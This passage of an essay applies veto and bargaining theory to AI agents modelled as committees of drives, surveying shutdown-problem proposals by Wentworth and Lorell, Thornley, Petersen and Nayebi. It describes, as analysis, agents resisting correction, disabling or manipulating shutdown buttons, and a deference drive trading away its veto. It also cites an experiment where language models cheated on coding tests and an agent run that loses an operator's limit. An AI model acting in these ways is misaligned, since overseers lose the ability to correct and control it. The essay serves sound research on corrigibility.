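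In *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, Galbraith (2015) observes that the veto makes it hard for the Council both to act and to correct its earlier decisions. She describes how the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with this problem. The agreement would lift the Council's sanctions, but if Iran later broke its commitments, there might not be enough votes to impose new ones. Resolution 2231 therefore provided that if a participating state reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

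A permanent member opposed to sanctions could usually veto them. Resolution 2231 changed what a veto could achieve without changing the voting rule. An opponent would need a new resolution to prevent sanctions from returning, and a permanent member in favour of sanctions could veto it.

The same reversal would help D in the example of the three drives. Suppose the agent needs new consent at every step to continue resisting, and becomes idle if its drives can't agree. D alone can then end the resistance by withholding consent. A proposal that gives a drive a veto therefore also has to specify what the agent does by default. But becoming idle doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as disabling its shutdown button.

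A veto also fails to protect the status quo if the other players can make the same change without the holder's consent. In an example from Tsebelis, France's right-wing majority tried to pass measures as government ordinances, which needed President François Mitterrand's signature, and he refused to sign. The majority then introduced the same measures in Parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

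A veto holder may be able to block the abolition of its own veto. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), removing the veto from the United Nations Charter would need ratification by two thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members. Any permanent member can therefore keep its veto, however many other states want to abolish it. A veto without such an amendment rule to protect it would be less secure.

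Tsebelis's theory leaves out one way a policy can change despite a veto. A player may accept an outcome worse than the status quo on one issue in return for a promise that his preferences will decide another. Tsebelis acknowledges that such deals are possible, but argues that including them would make almost any outcome acceptable to the veto players. His prediction that vetoes preserve the status quo therefore assumes that veto players judge each change separately.

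## AI agents modelled as committees whose members hold vetoes

Researchers who model an AI agent as a committee of subagents have also argued over Tsebelis's assumption, because subagents that can make deals covering several changes may agree not to use their vetoes. Much of this argument was in posts and comments on the forum LessWrong, and participants offered some of the main claims as sketches, not finished proofs.

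### Preferences that behave like a committee

Economists usually model an agent as maximising a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that has no such function. It likes pizza with both pepperoni and mushrooms best, and plain cheese least. It won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. An agent that was indifferent between the two would accept either swap if it were free. This agent's preferences are incomplete, meaning that it neither ranks these two options nor treats them as equal.

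A committee of two would act in the same way if each member had a veto and one cared only about having pepperoni, the other only about having mushrooms. Adding a topping to a plain pizza makes neither member worse off, so it passes. Swapping pepperoni for mushrooms makes the first member worse off, so he vetoes it, and the second member vetoes the opposite swap. Wentworth claims more generally that a committee requiring unanimity can reproduce any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Each member supplies one ranking of the options, and mathematicians call the smallest number of rankings needed to reproduce the preferences the order dimension, which is 2 for the pizza.

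Such a committee's final state depends on its starting state, as with the agent that kept resisting correction because it was already resisting. Wentworth's main example is a financial market. The traders make any exchange that harms none of them, but they never redistribute their wealth on their own. Two markets that face the same prices may therefore hold different portfolios if wealth has ended up with different traders.

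The result shows only that a committee could produce the agent's choices. An agent may have incomplete preferences without containing separate parts that could make deals with one another.

### A contract to waive vetoes

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that such a committee misses opportunities, a claim Wentworth had denied in the earlier post. In their example, two friends, David and John, share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

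| Friend | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Now and then someone offers John and David a different pizza, and they swap only if both prefer it. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They therefore never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

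Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract in which John agrees not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy and, in return, David agrees not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they then have a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether both friends gain depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose the only toppings are mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni. The friends are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then receive two offers. Each offer is equally likely to be either of the toppings they don't have. The table gives the chance that they end up with each topping, and their average utilities.

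| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% | 2.375 | 1.875 |
| Both always waive | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John always waives, David half the time | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |

If both waivers always apply, the friends have anchovy only half as often. Anchovy is David's favourite of the three, so he does worse than without a contract and won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw, made when the friends sign, that decides whether each waiver takes effect. The chances are set so that anchovy is exactly as likely as it is without the contract. In this case John's waiver always takes effect and David's does half the time. The contract then only replaces mushroom with pepperoni, a change both friends want.

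This works only if each friend has something to offer the other. If they always started with mushroom, they would never have anchovy without a contract, and David's promise to give it up would be worth nothing to John. John would lose from any contract that included his own waiver.

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. In the pizza example, the third option is anchovy. They argue that a randomised contract can then always shift some probability from the worse option to the better one while leaving the third as likely as before. Making one waiver more likely continuously raises the frequency of the third option, and making the other more likely lowers it, so some pair of chances should leave that frequency unchanged. Subagents stop gaining from new contracts only when no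 strong incompleteness remains, at which point the committee acts like a single agent maximising a utility function.

*Why Not Subagents?* presents this as an intuitive sketch and lists several problems with it. The friends look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they did, they might accept a worse pizza in the hope of swapping it for a better one later. A pizza's value would then change as time ran out or as they learned more about the likely offers, so the contract would have to adapt too. If David and John disagreed about which offers were likely, there might be no pair of chances that suited both. The bargaining could also break down. Commenters add that contracts can have high transaction costs, and that rational traders don't always reach efficient deals even without those costs.

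Wentworth and Lorell's argument is a problem for Thornley's idea of giving an agent incomplete preferences about when it shuts down. An agent with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one has no reason to spend resources to bring about either. If the argument is right, though, such an agent may have a reason to fill in the missing preferences. In a committee that included a deference drive, the equivalent would be a contract in which the drive waived its veto over some acts of resistance.

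### Whether an agent must complete its preferences

In his reply, Thornley blames the missed opportunities on the friends' decision rule, which considers one swap at a time and rejects it if either friend dislikes it. He proposes comparing whole sequences of swaps instead. Under his Caprice Rule, the agent rules out a sequence if another available sequence scores at least as well on every utility function and better on at least one. The agent then chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

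Suppose an agent with a mushroom pizza knows that it can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Under the veto rule, it refuses the anchovy and keeps the mushroom. The Caprice Rule doesn't let it keep the mushroom, because pepperoni is better on both utility functions. The agent accepts the anchovy, then either keeps it or swaps it for pepperoni. Neither final choice is worse on both utility functions than another available pizza, and the agent still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

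However, an agent that follows this rule doesn't give its parts vetoes. It may finish with anchovy, which John would have blocked because he ranks it below the mushroom they started with. Thornley's reply therefore defends incomplete preferences, but not the committee of veto holders that Wentworth first used to represent them.

The Caprice Rule relies on the agent foreseeing its options. If it doesn't foresee them, Thornley argues, it won't know that it has missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth objects that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which offers it will get. Thornley answers by extending the rule to lotteries. If accepting anchovy leads to an offer of pepperoni only half the time, the agent compares its mushroom pizza with that gamble. It may have no preference between them, in which case neither choice is a mistake. Similarly,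 he says, a person who can't rank a career in accountancy against one in music may also be unable to rank accountancy against a gamble that nearly always leads to music and occasionally to accountancy with one extra dollar of salary.

Thornley makes two concessions. The first is that a designer who looks ahead could still give an agent complete preferences, and training may make this hard to avoid. The second is that an agent with no preference between x and y loses nothing by its own standards if it comes to prefer x, whereas an agent that already prefers x will resist a change that would make it choose y. Thornley calls this a serious limitation, because his agent's willingness to shut down depends on its lacking certain preferences. He considers training the agent to value its current pattern of preferences, but he wouldn't want to rely on this remedy.

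Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a similar rule and proves that an agent following it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about the future. He also considers whether a long series of choices would gradually complete the agent's preferences. He argues that committing to a choice is not the same as preferring it. A mule that can't compare hay with water may pick the hay arbitrarily. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not come to prefer hay. For agents that face choices they had not foreseen, he proves that no gaps in their preferences close unless new options appear. New options may close some gaps, but never all of them, as long as some of the options can't be compared.

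Wentworth was not satisfied, because what the agent does after committing to a plan matters a great deal in the shutdown problem. The agent might arbitrarily pick a plan in which its button stays unpressed, and then stop its operators from pressing the button. Petersen answered that other parts of Thornley's proposal govern how the agent acts, but he had not yet worked out how his own rule combines with them.

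Wentworth also describes the agent as two subagents, one that wants the button pressed and one that wants it left alone. They might agree to cause a press when the first gains a lot from it, and to prevent one when the second gains a lot from preventing it. Petersen accepts that collusion looks like a major hurdle for an agent made of subagents, but his theorems are about a single agent with gaps in its preferences. Another participant argues that such an agent could notice how its preferences divide and make the same trade by itself, which Petersen disputes. Even if Petersen is right, his theorems don't rule out collusion when the deference drive is a separate party able to make deals.

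### Two subagents and a shutdown button

Wentworth and Lorell (2024) try to use this kind of bargaining in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. Their AI acts once, then someone either presses a shutdown button or doesn't, and then the AI acts again. The AI contains a task subagent and a shutdown subagent, each with its own utility function. Both must agree on every action, or the AI takes a default action.

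Each subagent plans as though nothing in the world could affect the button. The task subagent assumes that the button will stay unpressed, and the shutdown subagent assumes that it will be pressed. Each is therefore willing to give up its veto over the AI's second action in the case that it treats as impossible. The AI obeys the button because this trade lets the shutdown subagent alone choose the second action if someone presses the button, and the task subagent alone choose it otherwise.

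The two subagents still have vetoes over the first action, so the AI does nothing that either of them expects to be worse than the default. This should stop the AI from building another AI that pursues the task and ignores the button, since the shutdown subagent would object. Neither subagent should try to influence the button, because neither thinks it can. Wentworth and Lorell are less confident of this last claim than of the others.

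The default action has to be acceptable to people but not too attractive to the shutdown subagent. If the default is to do nothing, a shutdown subagent that is content with it will veto everything else. An idle default helped the deference drive in the example of the three drives, but here it could leave the AI permanently idle. One commenter suggests adding a second do-nothing action that gives the shutdown subagent one extra unit of reward. The subagent would then have a reason to make the deal, since it could take that action once it had control. Another commenter thinks choosing a default is almost certainly as hard as the original problem.

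Wentworth and Lorell want the task subagent to have most of the bargaining power, so that the AI does useful work until someone presses the button. A commenter doubts that designers can allocate bargaining power among subagents that all have a true veto. Any of the n subagents could demand 1/n of the gains and threaten to veto everything otherwise. Whether the threat is worthwhile depends on how the subagent expects the others to respond. The commenter considers vetoes that work only some of the time, but expects them to break other parts of the design without removing the threats. The core doesn't settle this, since it allows any split of the gains between two veto players.

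A subagent might also try to get rid of the other one. A commenter points out that both would have a reason to do so before anyone presses the button, since each is an obstacle to the other. The proposal sets this possibility aside, and lists as an unsolved problem how to make the subagents negotiate over the AI's actions when one of them might hack its way out and act independently. A veto inside an AI needs some mechanism to enforce it, which the proposal assumes but does not describe.

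Other objections arise because at least one subagent's assumption about the button is always wrong. An outsider with a realistic view of the button could win bets against the AI. The AI might also turn down good investments. Suppose an action loses one unit of utility now and gains ten at every later step. A shutdown subagent that expects to be shut down at the next step may count only the loss and veto the action. One reply is that the two subagents have different utility functions, so the shutdown subagent need not count the loss in the same way.

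The assumptions also leave the real button unprotected. One commenter imagines both subagents wanting to keep it in a guarded vault away from people, since they have bet heavily on its state and people could interfere with the reading. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their proposal doesn't try to make the AI keep the button working or keep its operators alive. The shutdown subagent can block anything that would leave it worse off in a world where the button presses itself, but it has no reason to object when the AI makes the button harder for people to reach.

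To allow for the button being pressed at any time, the design includes one subagent for each moment at which it could first be pressed. Extending the idea to other instructions would require many more subagents. A commenter warns that, with so many, even a small chance of a veto from each would make at least one veto nearly certain. If 500 subagents each had an independent 1% chance of vetoing an action, it would go ahead less than 1% of the time.

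### Nash bargaining over shutdown

Wentworth and Lorell don't specify how the subagents reach an agreement. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* tries a standard method, the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the option with the highest product of the two parties' utilities. John Nash showed that this is the only solution that leaves no way to benefit one party without harming the other, treats the parties alike, and doesn't depend on the units of utility or on options the parties would reject anyway.

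The task subagent's utility depends only on what the AI does. The shutdown subagent's utility is 1 if the AI shuts down after a press, 0 if it ignores the press, and a fixed number, c, if nobody presses the button. Suppose the task subagent gets 0.8 if the AI keeps working and 0.2 if it shuts down. After a press, the product of the two utilities is 0.8 × 0 = 0 if the AI ignores the button and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 if it shuts down, so it shuts down. It would do so however valuable the task was, as long as the task subagent's utility from a shutdown was above zero. If that utility were zero, both products would be zero and the AI would have no reason to obey.

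Before anyone has pressed the button, the AI compares the 0.2 it expects after a press with the 0.8 × c it expects without one. The second value is larger when c is above 0.25.

| Value of c | Product after a press | Product without a press | What the AI would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Preventing a press |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Neither |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | Causing a press |

For example, suppose c is 1 and there is a 50% chance of a press, so the expected product is 0.5. Suppose the AI could take an action that lowers that chance to 10% but reduces the task subagent's utility by 0.05 whether or not the press happens. The expected product would rise to 0.69, so the AI would take the action.

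Setting c to 0.25 removes the incentive only for these numbers. If a different first action limited the task subagent to 0.6 from continuing, the product without a press would be 0.15, and the AI would again have an incentive to get someone to press the button. Designers could try to adjust the utilities so that the two sides always match, which is known as utility indifference, but this approach has its own problems.

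The post's author doesn't claim to have refuted Wentworth and Lorell. In the Nash version, the AI uses its real estimate of how its actions affect the chance of a button press, whereas both subagents in Wentworth and Lorell's design ignore that effect. An AI that estimates this chance correctly can satisfy both parties' interests and still interfere with the button, so their design's protection against manipulation comes from the subagents' unrealistic assumptions.

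*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button in Thornley's conditions with shutdown requests of any kind, and applies the conditions only in specified circumstances. It still requires the agent not to prevent such requests, but allows the agent to cause them, since it might reasonably encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. The Nash agent fails even this weaker test when c is 1. When c is 0.1 it could pass, but it would seek shutdown because of an arbitrary number in its utility function, whether or not a catastrophe was likely.

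### Ranking deference above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) takes a different approach, in which deference has priority and is not a party to any bargain. The assistant in his basic model has three moves. It can disable its off switch and act, wait for a person to approve the action or switch it off, or switch itself off. Five objectives determine its choice, in this order of priority:

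- deference, which scores 1 for waiting and −1 for either of the other moves
- keeping the off switch usable
- truthfulness, which scores 1 if all the assistant's messages are true and −1 otherwise
- caution, which penalises actions that change what the assistant could achieve later
- the task, whose reward lies between −B and B

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these scores. If α₁ is the weight on deference and α₃, α₄ and α₅ are the weights on truthfulness, caution and the task, Nayebi requires that

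α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅.

Suppose the five weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and B is 1. Waiting instead of acting raises the deference score by 2, which adds 20 to the total. Acting could add at most 12 from truthfulness, 5 from caution and 2 from the task, for a total of 19. It gains nothing on the second objective, because waiting already keeps the switch usable. The assistant therefore waits, whatever the task offers.

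Deference requires the limit on the task reward. If B were 3 and the weights stayed the same, the task could contribute 6 instead of 2, acting could gain up to 23, and a large enough reward would outweigh deference. Within the limit, no reward is large enough, and there is no subagent whose consent the other objectives could bargain for. Deference doesn't depend on a default action either, since waiting is one of the assistant's ordinary moves.

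Nayebi proves that, under this condition and two similar ones, the best policy in a single round is to wait whenever possible, leave the off switch usable, send only true messages and take the least disruptive action. The assistant pursues its task only as far as these priorities allow. It can't lie to persuade someone to press the switch or leave it alone. But the truthfulness score measures only whether each message is true, so the assistant might still influence that person by choosing which truths to mention.

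*The Oversight Game* (2025) contrasts Nayebi's framework with an earlier model, the Off-Switch Game. In that model, an AI permits intervention only while it is uncertain about its own utility function, because the uncertainty gives it a reason to treat a person's decision to switch it off as information about what it should pursue. Nayebi's assistant waits even if it is certain what the person wants.

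*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives shutdown instructions stricter priority. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience, so this design doesn't need a limit on the reward. The paper points out that such a ranking can be combined with incomplete preferences.

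In practice, an AI would have to learn its objectives and might not plan perfectly. Nayebi proves that small errors in learning or planning cause at most a proportionate rise in the chance of a failure, such as lying or acting without waiting. The bound is tighter when the weights are further apart. In the example above, waiting beats acting by only 1 point in the worst case, so a slight error in what the assistant has learned could reverse its choice. Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. But he also shows that if an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the modified version will ever stop accepting correction.

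## When a veto holder gains by giving consent or giving up the veto

In Nayebi's design, deference can't be traded for anything else, but a deference drive with a veto can bargain, so it may trade deference away. A coalitional game can't directly represent a player trading away its veto, because the game fixes what each coalition can do. But we can compare the game before the trade with the game after it.

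A veto holder gains from the veto only by not using it. For example, Ann gets her core share of 1 by selling her painting, and she would get nothing if she refused both buyers.

A veto holder can waive the veto by consenting to one action it could have blocked, or surrender the veto by giving it up permanently.

### Why nobody buys out a veto over a fixed prize

Suppose Ann and Bob must both agree before they can divide a prize of 1, and they expect to split it equally. If Bob gives up his veto, Ann can take the whole prize. She gains a half and he loses a half, so the least he would accept for his veto is the most she would pay. The same is true for any other split they expect.

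This holds in every simple game whose players can already obtain the prize. They have 1 to share before the sale and at most 1 after it, so the buyers can't gain more than the seller loses. A buyout might still be worthwhile if the veto caused delays that shrank the prize, as it did in the laboratory committees where each failed vote halved the money. Otherwise, a trade can be profitable only if the veto blocks something worth more than what the players do instead.

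### Two plans for one agent

Suppose an agent has a task drive T and a deference drive D, and can carry out one of two plans. Plan A accepts correction and gives T a payoff of 6 and D a payoff of 0. Plan B resists correction and gives T a payoff of 10 and D a loss of L. If the agent stays idle, both drives get 0. T can compensate D, for instance by giving some of the agent's time to other things that D values.

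Plan A produces a total of 6 and plan B a total of 10 − L. If L is 3, B produces 7, and T could transfer 3.5 to D in return for its consent. That would leave T with 6.5 and D with 0.5, so both would be better off than under A without a transfer. The agent then resists correction with D's consent. If L is 5, T gains only 4 by switching from A to B, which is less than D's loss. The drives therefore choose A, and D's veto blocks resistance.

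D's share depends on what else it can block. Under a general veto, D can block both plans, so T can secure nothing alone. If L is 3, the core allows any split of the 7, so D's net share (the payment minus L) can be anything from 0 to 7. Under a targeted veto, D can block only plan B. T can then secure 6 by carrying out plan A without D's consent, so D's net share is between 0 and 1.

| Cost of plan B to D (L) | Plan with the larger total | D's net share, general veto | D's net share, targeted veto |
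|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, total 9 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 3 |
| 3 | B, total 7 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 1 |
| 5 | A, total 6 | 0 to 6 | 0 |
| 8 | A, total 6 | 0 to 6 | 0 |

Voting theory has a close counterpart to the targeted veto. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) describes voting by committees, in which people choose a set of objects and each object has its own winning coalitions. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) defines a "vetoer" of an object as someone who belongs to every winning coalition for it. A vetoer of one object may have no special power over the others, just as a permanent member of the Security Council has none over procedural questions.

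In the example, the size of D's share does not show whether its veto will last. With a general veto and L at 3, D can get the whole 7 while the agent resists correction. If a second drive could carry out the plans as well as T can, the core theorem would guarantee D the 7, and the agent would still resist. With a targeted veto and L at 5, D gets nothing and the agent accepts correction. A general veto would let D get up to 6 in that case, but only for consenting to a plan that does it no harm.

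Under both kinds of veto, the choice of plan depends only on whether L is below 4. The choice could be the same even if D had no veto. T would then be free to carry out B, but if L were 5, D could offer T 4.5 to choose A, and both would gain. Ronald Coase made this argument in 1960 about ranchers whose cattle damage a neighbour's crops. If bargaining costs nothing, the law on who must pay for the damage affects how much each side ends up with, but not how they use the land.

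Without a veto, though, T would carry out B unless D had something to offer in exchange for stopping. With a veto, D can block B without offering anything, and T needs something to offer for D's consent. If D cared only about correction, T could not compensate it, and D would block B whenever L was above zero.

### Trading votes

A veto holder can give a waiver in exchange for another waiver, as happened in the pizza contract. Legislators make similar trades. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016), which examines the US Congress, explains that majority rule gives each legislator one vote per bill, however much the bill matters to them. Someone who cares a lot about one bill and little about another can gain by exchanging votes with a colleague who has the opposite priorities. The incentive to trade is stronger when the vote is likely to be close.

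An ordinary vote can be cheap to buy. Suppose five people decide by majority on a motion that would cost each of them $3. A buyer promises each person one cent for voting yes, or $3.01 if their vote is decisive. Each person is then better off voting yes, whatever the others do. All five vote yes, so nobody's vote is decisive, and the buyer pays five cents in total for a motion that costs the voters $15. Ernesto Dal Bó analysed offers of this kind in 2007.

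If one of the five has a veto, the buyer has to pay that person the full $3.01, because the motion would fail without their vote. A veto therefore sets a minimum price for its holder's consent. In the example of the two plans, T can't get D's consent to B for less than L.

The floor protects only the veto holder. Suppose Ann would gain 3 from one motion and Bob would lose 1, while a second motion would do the reverse, and Carol would lose 4 from each. Under majority rule, both motions fail. If Ann and Bob agree to support each other's motion, both pass, so Ann and Bob gain 2 each and Carol loses 8. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (Jones, 2024) models trades on two issues between voters who don't know each other's preferences, and finds that trades typically make the group as a whole worse off, with some exceptions.

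The agent's overseers are in a weaker position than Carol, because they have no vote. The total of 7 from plan B includes T's gain and D's loss, but not the overseers' loss from resistance. Even if the overseers lose 100, T and D will choose B when L is 3. D's veto protects the overseers only to the extent that D counts their losses as its own.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) provides some evidence that, when AI systems negotiate, vetoes block changes that would harm someone without compensation. In 24 cases with conflicting interests, 15 changes passed under majority rule, and each left one constituency with fewer points. Under unanimity, only two changes passed in 24 cases, and both were mutual gains.

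Players also missed some mutual gains under unanimity. In a further 60 games under that rule, 26 passed a mutually beneficial change only when the display showed counts as well as a reminder of the voting threshold, and one passed such a change only without the counts. A veto may therefore last for a while because the parties overlook a profitable trade. If T and D overlooked the deal available when L is 3, the agent would continue to accept correction, but a better presentation of their options could end that.

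### Payment after a surrender

A player who waives a veto still has it for the next decision. Surrendering the veto changes the game, and by the core theorem, a former veto player in a simple game gets zero in any core division.

In the example of the two plans, D does even worse. Once D gives up its veto, T can carry out plan B alone, so T must get at least 10 in the core. When L is 3, the total is 7, and the only core division gives T 10 and D −3, so D bears the whole cost of plan B.

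Suppose T had promised to pay D 3.5 in every later round if D gave up its veto. Nothing in the game enforces that promise, and once D has no veto, it has nothing to withhold if T doesn't pay. D therefore needs the payment in advance. If the drives face the same choice ten times and L is always 3, D should ask for at least 30. T would pay up to 40 if its alternative were to carry out plan A every time.

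If T pays in advance, it faces the opposite risk, that D takes the money and keeps the veto. They could reduce this risk by proceeding in stages, with T making a payment before each stage and D then giving up its veto over one type of action.

Waivers make it easier to rely on promises, because D can refuse its consent next time. Suppose T carries out plan B in every round and pays D an amount p afterwards. If T ever fails to pay, D never consents to B again. Let δ be the value now of getting 1 in the next round. Under a targeted veto, T can save p by cheating, but it then gets 6 instead of 10 − p in every later round. Paying is worthwhile for T if

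p ≤ δ(4 − p)/(1 − δ), or p ≤ 4δ.

D needs at least 3, so this arrangement can work only if δ is at least 0.75. Under a general veto, D can also threaten to block plan A, which would leave T with nothing. This raises the limit on the payment to 10δ, so a payment of 3 is possible with δ as low as 0.3. After a surrender, T loses nothing in later rounds by cheating, so paying is not worthwhile for T, however patient it is.

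*Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* points out that members of Congress can also check whether a partner has kept a bargain, because roll calls show how everyone voted. If the partner broke it, they can withhold their vote on the next bill. A former veto holder can see that a payment hasn't arrived but can no longer respond by withholding consent.

Surrender can also waste value that waivers would preserve. Suppose L is 3 in half of the rounds and 5 in the other half. With waivers, D consents to plan B when L is 3 and blocks it when L is 5, so the total averages 6.5. After a surrender, T carries out B every time and the total averages 6, unless D has enough to compensate T for choosing A. Surrender would therefore benefit the two drives only if negotiating the waivers used up more than 0.5 per round. If L were always 3, waivers would already achieve the highest possible total, and the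 only gain from surrender would be avoiding the negotiations. In this example, the agent is more likely to end up resisting correction through a series of waivers than through an outright sale of the veto.

### When market power lowers its holder's share

A player might give up a veto without payment if the veto reduced its share. Economists have found something similar with monopolies. A monopolist resembles a veto player when nobody else can gain from trade without him.

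In 1973, Shitovitz asked whether a single large trader in a market of tiny ones always does at least as well in the core as in his worst competitive equilibrium, where everyone takes prices as given. Aumann showed in *Disadvantageous monopolies* (1973) that he may not. Busetto, Codognato and colleagues (2023), in *Antitrust in the Edgeworth Box*, recount that Aumann gave three examples, which he considered counterintuitive. Cave (1980), in *Losses Due to Merger*, describes one in which the core contains only two outcomes. One is the competitive outcome that would result if the monopolist acted as many independent traders. The other, which requires him to act as a single trader, is strictly worse for him.

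An example by Postlewaite and Rosenthal shows how this can happen with five traders. *The core and the bargaining set in glove-market games* (Apartsin and Holzman, 2003) presents it as a market where a pair of gloves is worth 1. Two traders own two left gloves each and three own one right glove each, so together they can make three pairs. One left-glove owner and two right-glove owners can make two pairs, and the remaining two traders can make the third. Since the total is 3, each group must get exactly the value of the pairs it can make in any core allocation. This is true however we form the groups, so a left-glove owner and one right-glove owner always get 1 together, and adding a second right-glove owner always raises this to 2. Each right-glove owner therefore gets 1, and the left-glove owners get nothing.

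In a game where three people own one right glove each, two people own two left gloves each, and every pair is worth 1, the right-glove owners get all 3 in the core if they stay separate. If they merge, they become a veto player, because nobody can make a pair without them. But they can no longer form the smaller groups that held the left-glove owners to zero. Without one of the left-glove owners, the others can make only two pairs, so each left-glove owner can now get up to 1. The merged owner can therefore get anything from 1 to 3, while the separate owners were sure of 3 in total. Judged by the core alone, the right-glove owners would do at least as well by splitting up again and giving up their joint veto.

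Aumann, whom Cave quotes, explains that the core depends only on what a coalition can guarantee itself, whereas a monopolist's power comes from "the harm he can cause by refusing to trade". Similarly, under a general veto with L at 3, D's net share in the core can be zero because D can secure nothing alone, even though it could deny T the entire 7. The low end of D's range is therefore weak evidence that D would gain by giving up its veto.

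The merger lowers the right-glove owners' guaranteed total from 3 to 1 under the core, but raises it from 0 to 1 under the bargaining set. Michael Maschler argued that the left-glove owners would be unlikely to accept zero, since the total falls from 3 to 2 if either of them leaves. Apartsin and Holzman report that the bargaining set contains divisions that give the three separate right-glove owners anything from 0 to 3 between them. After the merger, the market has a veto player and the bargaining set equals the core, so the merged owner gets at least 1.

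Whether Aumann's effect occurs also depends on the market. *Advantageous monopolies* (1977) proves that it can't occur when all the small traders are of one type and the core outcome treats them equally. Busetto and colleagues prove that it disappears when the monopolist chooses how much to sell and the small traders take the resulting price as given. *Monopoly in Bilateral Exchange* (Busetto, Codognato and colleagues, 2025) finds that for every outcome of such a monopoly, the core contains an outcome that the monopolist prefers.

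Merging can also hurt players who already have vetoes. In an example from Cave, three people must all agree on how to divide a dollar, and Nash bargaining gives each a third. If two of them merge and bargain as one, they get half the dollar, or a quarter each. Conversely, a veto holder could gain by splitting in two, provided each part had its own veto. If D became two drives with separate general vetoes, one concerned with shutdown and the other with correction, their combined net share of the 7 from plan B would rise from 3.5 to about 4.7, and the agent would still resist correction.

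## Does the core result show that a deference drive would be strong?

The core theorem is about dividing a prize. To infer from it that a deference drive would be strong, we have to add several claims about AI agents. The following argument is a reconstruction of that inference:

1. The agent's drives are players in a coalitional game.
2. No coalition of drives can do anything without the deference drive.
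3. The drives settle on a core division.
4. The deference drive values its share.
5. A larger share helps the disposition to defer survive.

The argument is that if all this is true, the veto makes the deference drive strong and lasting. One commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* came close to the first half of this argument, and thought that any subagent with a veto could demand a share of the gains. But the commenter was writing about threats, not the core, and raised the demand as a problem for the design.

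The first three premises imply that the deference drive gets the whole prize only if every coalition wins or loses outright and no other drive has a veto. An agent can hardly work on its task without its drive to do the task, so that drive may well be a second veto player. The core would then not guarantee the deference drive any share of the prize.

### Drives as players

Some researchers already describe language models in terms of competing drives. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, suggest that training instils one drive to follow laws and social norms and another to obey the user and cut costs. Richard Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation, pursue their own interests and bargain over how the agent's goals develop. A goal that secured influence early could then keep it after other goals had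 become much more sophisticated. If training instilled deference early, deference might keep its influence in the same way.

Ngo calls this picture speculative, but finds it plausible for subagents that correspond to broad worldviews and less plausible for lower-level ones. A disposition to stop when told to could be a simple habit that involves no understanding of the agent's other drives.

Drives can also conflict without bargaining. Two tendencies may pull the agent's choice in opposite directions, with the stronger one prevailing. Neither makes offers, forms coalitions or holds out for better terms, so the theory of coalitional games does not apply to them.

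Such a game also needs a worth for every coalition of drives. To estimate what the other drives are worth without deference, we could train a version of the system that lacks deference and measure its performance on tasks. But that would produce a score on the designers' tests, not a payoff to the remaining drives, and the retrained system might have different drives altogether.

### What the veto covers

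A veto over everything is easiest to imagine in something outside the AI model. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt dangerous technologies, points out that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. To send an email, the model produces a request, and the program with access to the account sends it. If that program refused every request that the overseers had not approved, it would have a general veto. However, it would gain nothing by consenting and would have no use for payment, so it would not be a player in the game. Its strength would come from controlling accounts and passwords.

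In the model, most of what an agent does, such as sorting files or drafting letters, doesn't conflict with a drive not to resist correction. The drive would therefore probably veto only resistance, and in the two-plan example it could then gain at most what resistance adds to the total.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) includes an experiment in which deference had this kind of narrow effect, changing how language models responded to oversight but not how they did their task. The models had to write code that passed a series of tests, while another model checked whether they were cheating or disguising their reasoning. They cheated about 92% of the time, both with their ordinary goal and with a version of it rewritten to accept shutdown. With the rewritten goal, however, they no longer tried to avoid being shut down for cheating.

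Even a targeted veto works only if the agent recognises when it applies. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compares two runs of an agent investigating a failed software release. The operator asks for a plan to restore the previous version, but tells the agent not to touch the live system and to wait for the release owner if a trial check fails. The check fails in both runs, and the agent takes the same steps up to that point. The runs diverge only after the agent's summary of the task in one run no longer includes the limit.

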